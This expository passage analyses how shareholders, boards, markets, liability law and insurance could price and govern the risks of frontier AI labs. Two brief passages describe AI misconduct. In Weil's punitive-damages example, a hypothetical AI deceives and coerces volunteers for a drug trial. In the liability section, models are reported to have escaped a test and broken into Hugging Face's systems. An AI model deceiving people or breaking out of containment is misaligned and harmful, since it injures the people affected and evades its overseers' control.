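Shareholders of listed companies can also ask for a vote on a particular question. Under federal rules, an investor who has held $2,000 of an American company's shares for three years can usually submit a proposal. Most proposals only advise the board, which may ignore them even if they win a majority, so they are much weaker than the binding vote in *Exit versus Voice*.

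Advice can still have some effect. Broccardo and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which companies that received proposals from environmental investors later reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. They also report that the share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in the first half of 2021. Support for such proposals has since fallen.

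Shareholder proposals about AI have mostly asked companies to publish information. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, received about 37 percent of the vote. It asked Apple to report on how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. Such a report would do little for a shareholder who wants to slow AI development, though it might help customers and regulators see what the company was doing.

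Where a founder has most of the votes, the total doesn't show how other shareholders voted. Suppose a similar proposal won 37 percent of the outside votes at Meta and Zuckerberg voted against it. Outsiders have about 39 percent of all votes, so the official result would be 14 percent in favor. Even if every outside shareholder supported a proposal, it would lose by 61 percent to 39. Companies have no duty to publish the level of support among outsiders, which has to be calculated by removing the founder's votes from the total.

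American regulators have made shareholder proposals easier to block. In February 2025, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let companies omit more proposals on social issues that matter little to their business. Companies had usually asked the staff whether they would object before omitting a proposal, but in November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests until the end of September 2026. A company could now decide for itself whether it had good grounds to omit a proposal, and a shareholder who disagreed might have to go to court.

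State law can be stricter still. In the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), pension funds and other large investors objected to SpaceX's plan to use new rules in Texas, where the company is incorporated. A shareholder with a proposal would have to hold at least 3 percent of the voting shares for six months and seek support from the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Musk had 85.1 percent of the votes before the offering, so any other shareholder with a proposal would have to seek his support.

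### How fund managers vote

Fund managers usually vote on proposals without asking savers what they want. In the 2024 season, BlackRock supported about 4 percent of the environmental and social proposals it voted on. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States. Both said many of the proposals asked for too much or would not make the company more valuable.

These votes do not show that savers would have voted the same way. Broccardo and colleagues note that the law expects fund managers to vote in their clients' interest, which managers often take to mean only the clients' financial interest. A saver with a λ well above zero might give up 33 cents for a safeguard, but such a manager votes as though λ were zero.

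Broccardo and colleagues see three possible solutions: a manager can ask savers for their views before a vote, let them cast the votes themselves, or advertise a voting policy and let savers choose a fund that suits them. BlackRock has begun to let some clients direct their votes. Moving money to a fund with a better voting policy may achieve more than selling a company's shares, because it shifts votes from the old fund to the new one.

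Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, votes more independently. It supported the AI proposal at Apple. In November 2025 it announced that it would vote, against the wishes of Microsoft's management, for a report on the risks of the company's business in countries with serious human rights problems. It also planned to vote against keeping the chief executive, Satya Nadella, as chairman. The fund owned about 1.35 percent of Microsoft, worth some $50 billion, which was too little to decide the result. But it publishes its votes in advance, so other investors can follow them.

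The fund belongs to the Norwegian public, and elected politicians set its general mandate. This gives Norwegians a modest collective say over American AI companies, in proportion to their country's wealth. A country without large savings has no similar way to influence these companies.

### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

A legal right to control a company can fail when the people the company depends on refuse to cooperate. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had no seat on the board.

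Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Four days after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced that he would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The board had the power to dismiss Altman but not to make anyone work for his replacement. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers, who could leave unusually easily because Microsoft already had the computing power they needed and access to OpenAI's technology. In Hirschman's terms, a credible threat of exit made their voice powerful. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their holdings at a valuation of about $86 billion.

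Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the board, not to a concern about safety, although many people had seen the crisis as a fight between safety and profit. We therefore cannot infer from it how employees would react if a board stopped a model that many of them thought dangerous. Some might side with the board. In March 2026, OpenAI staff were among those who pressed the company to tighten its Pentagon contract.

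The trustees at Anthropic and the foundation at OpenAI could face the same difficulty. Each can replace directors, who can replace a chief executive, but if all the staff left, the lab would be worth little and would probably make nobody safer. A few thousand employees may therefore have more say over a frontier lab than millions of shareholders. The employees understand the technology better than most investors do, but nobody elected them, and many own shares in the company.

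### Protection from shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI have both deliberately protected their boards from shareholders. Each is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of what this structure might prevent. Musk offered far more than the company seemed to be worth, and the law professor Stavros Gadinis says its directors therefore had a legal duty to accept, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered things other than the price.

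The founders' votes give Anthropic stronger protection. The takeover described earlier could not succeed there without the founders' agreement, because no buyer could get a majority of the votes by buying shares from the public. The founders could also delay a model for six months without fearing that shareholders would replace them.

The same votes would protect the founders if they abandoned the mission. A public benefit corporation has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit, and ABC News points out that public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. If Anthropic's leaders decided that releasing a dangerous model quickly was best for humanity, shareholders who disagreed could do little except sell their shares. The trust could replace most of the directors, an important check that has no equivalent at Meta or SpaceX, but the trustees do not answer to the public either.

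How much outsiders lose depends on how they would have voted. Judging by the voting records of BlackRock and Vanguard, most large funds would have rejected costly safeguards, so giving ordinary shareholders control of Anthropic in 2026 would probably have made it less cautious. That could change if more savers directed their own votes, since even slightly altruistic savers might support safeguards that their fund managers now oppose.

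Investors have shown little sign of minding weak shareholder rights, and they bought Anthropic's shares knowing how few rights came with them. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, newly listed technology companies with several classes of shares did about 19 percentage points better than comparable stocks over three years, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. The figures help explain why objections from pension funds have not stopped companies from giving founders extra votes. They don't show that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies may simply be able to demand more votes.

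The Council of Institutional Investors suggests a compromise in which extra votes expire seven years after a company goes public unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. Anthropic's founders could lose their special votes in 2033 under that rule. The company's actual terms let them keep those votes until fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Once the founders lost their special votes, public shareholders would have a real say over three of the seven directors, but the trustees would still choose the other four because the trust's share never expires.

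## Harms that buyers and investors do not pay for

Founders, trustees and small shareholders might each reach a different decision about a risky model, but they would all be reading the same accounts, which leave out most of the harm to outsiders. Economists describe the problem with two conditions. A company that seeks profit keeps expanding until the next unit costs it as much as it brings in:

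marginal private benefit = marginal private cost.

If each unit also harms outsiders, everyone together would do better if the company stopped earlier, where

marginal private benefit = marginal private cost + marginal external cost.

"Marginal" refers to the next unit, such as one more model released or one month less spent testing it.

### A small chance of a very large harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If each life is worth $1 million, a low figure by the standards of rich countries, the expected loss is

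8 billion × $1 million × 1/100,000 = $80 billion.

The company is worth $1 trillion, and the catastrophe would wipe it out. Its owners therefore expect to lose

$1 trillion × 1/100,000 = $10 million.

If the release earns $1 billion, the owners come out $990 million ahead. Everyone together loses about $79 billion, unless the model does other people at least that much good. The owners bear only one eight-thousandth of the expected harm to life, whatever its probability, so people who disagree about how likely the harm is can still agree on the owners' share.

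The lab's 5,000 employees would die too, but at $1 million a life, their deaths add only $50,000 to the company's expected loss.

Suppose that each month of extra testing costs the company $200 million and halves the remaining risk. The first month prevents $40 billion of expected harm and the second prevents $20 billion. For society, testing is worthwhile through the eighth month, which still prevents about $310 million. The company itself would save only $5 million from the first month, so it does no extra testing.

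Limited liability increases the share of harm that investors do not pay for. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they never owe more. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a fifth of it, and one worth $20 billion could pay for at most 0.4 percent. With a 1 percent chance of such an accident, the smaller company's owners would expect to lose $200 million and outsiders about $50 billion. The labs with the least to lose therefore have the weakest financial reason to be careful. Liability law and insurance can make companies pay for more of the harm, but only up to what they or their insurers can afford.

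Competition makes caution more expensive, because customers may leave during a delay, and makes it seem less useful. Suppose a lab thinks that if it holds back a dangerous model, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will release an equivalent one. Holding back then removes only a tenth of the risk. The benefit to the public falls from $80 billion to $8 billion, which is still far more than the profit, but the benefit to the lab falls from $10 million to $1 million.

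The argument that "someone else will do it" justifies a lab's release only if the rival's release would replace the lab's own. If the rival will release its model anyway, and each model brings a separate danger, two releases are about twice as risky as one.

Some of the harms are already happening. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. It concludes that environmental damage from AI falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few well-resourced companies and other actors benefit. Governments know how to measure and tax emissions, but they have no way to measure the chance that a model helps somebody make a weapon.

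### Benefits that labs cannot charge for

Markets can also make some kinds of AI development too slow, because developers are not paid for all the benefits they create. Suppose a research project would cost a lab $2 billion and bring in $1.5 billion in sales. Rivals, universities and hospitals would learn from the results and gain another $6 billion without paying. The project is worth $5.5 billion more than it costs, but the lab turns it down because it would lose $500 million.

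Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey suggested that labs also collect only part of what AI is worth to their own users. This affects a lab's decision in the same way as an externality, because a product can be well worth making and still lose money. It is not strictly an externality, since the users are part of the transaction.

The missing costs and benefits do not cancel out, because they come from different work. A lab gets too little reward for a malaria vaccine whose design anyone can copy, and pays too little for the harm a general model might do by helping someone make a virus. Even if the two errors were equally large in dollars, the lab would do too little of the first kind of work and too much of the second. Both errors discourage safety research, because other labs can use the results for free and most of the people the research protects are not customers.

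### How much risk is worth taking

Faster growth and longer lives might be worth some risk of catastrophe. Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), works out how much risk a planner would accept who cares about everyone's welfare. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with an AI that raises consumption by g percent a year and has a δ percent chance each year of ending humanity. The planner should keep using it as long as

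δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10 percent, the planner starts using the AI only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar adds less to their lives. The planner eventually stops, at a point that depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, but if it is 2 or more, no amount of consumption can raise welfare above a certain limit.

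With a yearly risk of 1 percent and γ equal to 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out in that time. With γ equal to 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57 percent at a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts with either value of γ. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", and the results depend heavily on them.

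Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept in exchange for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
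|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because the planner is trading one risk of death for another and longer life does not lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1 percent would save about 40 million of the world's eight billion people each year, or 110,000 a day. A release that brought about this reduction one day sooner would save more lives than the 80,000 expected deaths in the earlier example, though any particular release might not do so.

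Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the extinction risk that a planner would accept from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases, because extinction would prevent so many future lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until research has made AI safer. Including it would favour delay. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk.

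A company's decision bears little relation to the planner's, so when the two agree, it is largely by luck. At a 1 percent risk of extinction, the owners of a trillion-dollar lab expect to lose $10 billion, so they gain from any release that earns more than that. Jones's planner would also accept a 1 percent risk if the AI brought growth of 10 percent and γ were 2. But the owners would gain just as much if the model added nothing to growth and earned the same money by taking customers from a rival.

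People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. In the first model, with γ equal to 2, an average American accepts a yearly risk of up to 1.7 percent. Someone who consumes half as much accepts up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much accepts only 0.8 percent. Poorer people accept more risk because they have more to gain from growth, which the model assumes will reach them. Giving poor countries more say over AI might therefore speed up its development, and the public would not necessarily be more cautious than the rich.

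### What people would pay for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

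How much of this a country should actually spend depends on how well the money works. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With deliberately cautious figures of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right side is 1.8 percent, so the country should spend a little under 2 percent of its income.

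Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, or about $13,400 a person, every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9 percent.

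Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including extinction risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Someone who accepts the model but puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent can still conclude that the country should spend nothing.

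These figures give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, so even those who care only about people alive today have enough reason to support it.

People still would not buy AI safety individually. In Jones's main case, if every American spent a dollar on reducing the risk, each would at first get about three dollars' worth of safety. If only one of the roughly 340 million did, that person would get about a hundred-millionth of a dollar's worth. Jones avoids this problem by having one representative person choose for everybody, as a government does, whereas people in a market choose separately. He writes that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities" and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly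 inefficient. One policy he raises is a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Buying what one wishes did not exist

People can also buy a product that they would prefer nobody had. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap. It can arise when a popular product makes life worse for those who go without it. The paper's examples are students who miss out socially because they are not on social media, and people who seem low in status because they own no luxury brands.

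Suppose a student would be content if an app did not exist. Once all their friends are on it, staying off would cause loneliness that the student would pay $60 to avoid, while joining would waste time that the student values at only $20. The student joins, and would not quit for less than $40. An economist who asks how much the student would need to be paid to quit concludes that the app is worth $40 to them, even though the student would pay $20 for it to disappear.

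Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with American college students, using real incentives. Both platforms made students better off by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but worse off when the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms. The researchers also found that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

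The experiments did not test AI, and chatbots are less social than TikTok, but a student may still use one because the rest of the class does, and a law firm may use one because its competitors have cut their fees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of AI's value to its users relies on the standard measure, which assumes that everyone else keeps AI, so it includes whatever people would pay to avoid falling behind. To separate that amount from the value of the tools themselves, researchers could ask the same people what they would pay, or need to receive, for everyone to give up AI at once.

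A common complaint about critics of AI is that they use it themselves. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports that Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company called Verb, made this complaint about people who oppose data centres. He suggested that many would struggle to choose between removing all data centres and keeping ChatGPT. This was a challenge, not a survey result, and Verb sells people's data to buyers that include AI developers.

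About 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from 33 percent two years earlier, and roughly one in four used them every day. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. These totals don't show how many people hold that view and use AI anyway. If 51 percent object to the pace and 49 percent use chatbots, the two groups could in principle be entirely separate, though some people surely belong to both.

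The philosopher Mark Sagoff offered one answer in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He had asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many would happily have gone to the resort, but nearly all of them thought it would be wrong to build it. Sagoff distinguished what people want for themselves as consumers from what they judge, as citizens, that their society should do. He argued that those judgements call for argument and a public decision. On this view, adding up what people would pay for the valley and the resort would not show whether the resort should be built.

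Sagoff's distinction resembles Arrow's between tastes and values, but Sagoff drew a stronger conclusion from it. If a view about the pace of AI is a judgement about what is right, the person who holds it does not have to back it with money. The critic who uses ChatGPT also has a simpler defence, because quitting alone would barely affect the pace of AI, particularly after leakage.

Economists who trust purchases more than polls can point to real weaknesses in polling. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, and few pollsters mention what they might lose if it slowed down, such as an earlier cure or a less expensive subscription. Answers also change with the wording of the question. A person who pays $20 every month has at least considered whether the product is worth the money. People can also be careless or selfish when they judge as citizens, as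 when a homeowner opposes new housing in the name of the environment.

The reply shows that polls are weak evidence of how much people would sacrifice to slow AI down. Purchases aren't good evidence either, because no purchase lets people choose slower development. Bursztyn and colleagues' method would provide better evidence, since it gives people a reason to answer honestly about a change that would affect everybody. Until researchers use it to ask about AI, the polls show only that many people would like slower development, not how much they would sacrifice for it, which nobody has measured.

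### Whether asset prices register the danger

Investors have money at stake, so share and bond prices might reflect a more careful judgement of the danger than polls do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the best place to look is real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People save less if they expect to be either much richer or dead in the future, and borrowers then have to offer more interest.

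A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses the idea. With a term for the risk of death, it is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ has the same meaning as in Jones's models. If ρ is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone came to expect growth of 30 percent, it would rise to 31 percent. If they instead expected a 10 percent yearly chance of extinction, it would rise to 13 percent.

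Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In early 2023, they observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy in that time or investors were badly underestimating it. They consider share prices harder to interpret because rapid growth would raise companies' profits but also make investors discount future profits more heavily, and extinction would end the profits.

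Even a sharp rise in interest rates would not reveal whether investors were hopeful or afraid. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that "doom" and "bliss" affect prices identically in a standard model, because a bond is worthless both to someone who is dead and to someone who already has everything they could want.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a later version of the same research by Andrews and Farboodi, examines interest rates on American government bonds around 30 days on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from November 2022 to December 2025. Rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took the releases as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

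To check whether the fall in rates was due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. A fall this large would rarely happen by chance within 15 trading days on either side of a release. The evidence was weaker over 30 days on either side. The researchers also used forecasts on the website Metaculus to identify 17 releases that led people to expect general AI sooner. Rates fell mainly around these releases, with no clear effect around the other 13.

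In the researchers' simplest model, the average release would have to reduce expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduce the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. Taken literally, this could mean that investors felt safer each time a lab released a new model. It is an odd conclusion, and there are several others to choose from:

- Workers who expect AI to take their wages may save more, even if the economy as a whole grows faster. A model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) has growth rising from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero.
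- The gains from AI may go to rich people, who save much of their income and so push rates down.
- Faster growth might make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, so investors would accept less interest. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts somewhat against this.
- The kind of model may matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated the test with models that anyone can download, and according to Andrews and Farboodi, rates rose around those releases.

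Andrews and Farboodi say that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Interest rates also respond to many things besides AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that one Federal Reserve governor attributed strong downward pressure on the underlying rate to tariffs and other fiscal policy. The tests provide some evidence that investors expect AI to matter a great deal, but almost no evidence that investors have measured the danger.

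Markets are also badly suited to measuring the risk of human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. Prices normally come to reflect what the best-informed people know because an investor who sees a risk that others have missed can bet on it, profit when it happens and have more to bet with next time.

A person who expects the world to end can trade on that belief in two ways, and neither works well. The first is to borrow now and spend the money, which pushes interest rates up a little. But banks lend according to income, so a few worried people cannot borrow enough to affect a market as large as the one for American government debt. The second is to bet that other people will become worried. If the real yield on a 30-year bond rose from 2 to 3 percent, the bond's price would fall by about a quarter, and anyone who had bet against it would profit before any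 catastrophe. That bet pays only if fear spreads well before the catastrophe, so prices would not reflect a disaster that came without warning.

Even perfectly informed investors would barely react to the release in the example at the start of this section. An extra 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction within a year should add a thousandth of a percentage point to the interest rate on a one-year loan, far less than the rate moves on an ordinary day. The lab would also bear little of that cost, because other borrowers, such as hospitals and families with mortgages, would pay the higher rate too. In practice, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on the bonds of financially sound companies also fell around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer, so borrowing became slightly cheaper, if anything.

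## Using liability, insurance and purchasing rules to price AI risk

Markets leave out most of the harm that AI could do to outsiders because labs don't have to pay for it. Courts could charge labs for this harm through damages, insurers through premiums, investors through special bonds, and large customers through conditions of purchase. These charges change what a lab does only if somebody can estimate the risk, the lab can pay, and safer behaviour lowers the charge.

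### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability law gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out how this limit affects the care it takes. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and L the loss if one happens. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimise

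x + p(x) × L.

A company that owns only y will minimise x + p(x) × y instead. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. Such people take too little care and also take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

The choice of legal rule can determine whether a lab buys a safeguard. Suppose a lab worth $20 billion runs a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion accident, and a $150 million safeguard would halve that risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, injurers pay however careful they were. But the owners can lose no more than the lab's $20 billion, so the safeguard would cut their expected losses by only $100 million, and they would not buy it. Under a negligence rule, only careless injurers pay. If courts treated the safeguard as proper care, buying it would free the owners from liability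 and cut their expected losses by $200 million, so they would buy it.

A negligence rule therefore works better against a defendant with too little money to cover the harm. But a court has to know what proper care is, and the AI industry has no settled standard. A careful lab would also pay nothing for the remaining risk, so it would have no reason to ask whether the model was worth building.

### Punitive damages for near misses

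Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to make AI labs pay for the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. In Noema, he compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where the law often makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Because no court could collect damages for a disaster that killed a million people, he wants juries to add the cost of that risk to the damages for smaller, related accidents.

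His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer evidently released a system that it did not control as well as it thought. If training and releasing the system also created a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the cost of extinction, divided among the patients. The punitive damages for one patient are

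S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to collect damages for.
- CP is the patient's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages that the developer should have expected to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against this patient's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a precaution that halves the injury cuts the risk by 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
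- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

At $1 million a life, a one in a million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $8 billion. A patient who is owed $2 million of a total $40 million in ordinary damages would receive a twentieth of that $8 billion, or $400 million, in punitive damages. If EP is half of EA, the punitive award falls to $200 million. Precautions that protected patients but left the risk of extinction unchanged would lower the ordinary damages the lab expected to pay, but not the punitive damages.

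Juries would estimate N with help from expert witnesses, who could test how capable a model is of causing particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so. Juries would have to base the estimate on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model. Weil accepts that several estimates might be reasonable.

One of Weil's shortcuts, estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, would make the damages too low. Suppose the system had only a 10 percent chance of harming any patients before somebody withdrew it. The expected ordinary damages were then $4 million, not $40 million, and the formula gives total punitive damages of $80 billion. The shortcut gives $8 billion, so beforehand the lab would expect to pay only $800 million for an $8 billion risk.

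Shavell's problem also returns if the risk is large enough. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, N is $8 trillion, more than any lab is worth.

*The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists other gaps. Some disasters may come without a smaller accident first. Nobody is likely to win a lawsuit over an election distorted by misinformation, or over a published research result that helped rivals catch up and made everyone hurry. Labs might move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that use AI are often immune from lawsuits. In an online discussion, Weil also conceded that labs might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. He proposes giving heavy weight to EP, which is probably the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

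The escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026 shows how little a developer might pay in ordinary damages for a serious failure. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the intrusion did no substantial harm. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and its request for $100 million of computing for shared defences had not succeeded by August. Ordinary damages would depend on the slight harm done, whereas under Weil's formula OpenAI would also pay for the harm the same models might have caused.

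### How a premium can change behaviour

Insurers charge for risk every year, before anything goes wrong. Suppose a start-up worth $100 million has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $500 million accident, and could halve that chance by spending $4 million a year on better containment of its models.

| | Without the containment | With the containment | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured: the owners' expected loss | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
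| Fully insured: expected claims plus 30 percent for the insurer | $13 million | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |

Insurance would lead the start-up to buy containment it would otherwise skip, but only if the insurer can check whether it has done so. If the insurer charges $13 million either way, the start-up saves nothing by being careful. And because the insurer pays for any accident, the start-up has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

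The start-up would not choose to buy the policy, because it would be paying $13 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. Shavell makes the same point about the person with $30,000, who would spend seven tenths of the premium on $100,000 of cover insuring losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Compulsory cover solves this, but Shavell shows that it can backfire when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, a conclusion he also reaches in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Because a lab that nobody can sue has nothing to insure, insurance also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

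Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they paid for fire damage and needed reliable tests of electrical equipment. Car insurers fund the institute that crash-tests American cars. By contrast, according to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked their customers' security only superficially, and arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

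Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to explain such differences. Insurance reduces harm overall when insurers' inspections, conditions and pricing prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, since customers already punish companies for defective products. Frontier AI fits this description, and Trout adds that its founders tend to be overconfident and that a serious accident at one lab would damage every lab's reputation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so would probably gain if more companies had to buy it.

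### The insurers' retreat

In 2026, most large insurers were preparing to cover less AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI from their standard business policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. One proposed exclusion covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover over a false accusation that it used AI. Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its own.

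Insurers have trouble seeing how their customers use AI, and they have few past losses from which to calculate a premium. They also worry that many customers will make claims at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, claims come to about $100 million a year and rarely exceed $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Average yearly claims are the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

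Specialist AI policies exist, with limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Google also arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with three insurers, though Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such deals as exceptions. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both have reportedly considered a captive, an insurer owned by the lab itself, but a pure captive adds no outside money or independent judgement.

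These limits weaken the case for insurance at the largest labs. OpenAI's $300 million of coverage is less than 0.04 percent of its March 2026 valuation. OpenAI could cover a loss of that size itself, and a $1 trillion disaster would exhaust both the insurer and the lab. At this scale, an insurer is useful mainly as an inspector with its own money at stake.

The exclusions mostly affect the labs' customers. OpenAI's standard business contract limits what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, so a clinic that pays $50,000 a year could recover no more than that for most kinds of harm. A clinic without insurance might decide not to use AI. That would slow the spread of AI, but it would penalise clinics with careful suppliers as much as those with careless ones.

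The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. But CSIS notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to develop.

### Compulsory cover

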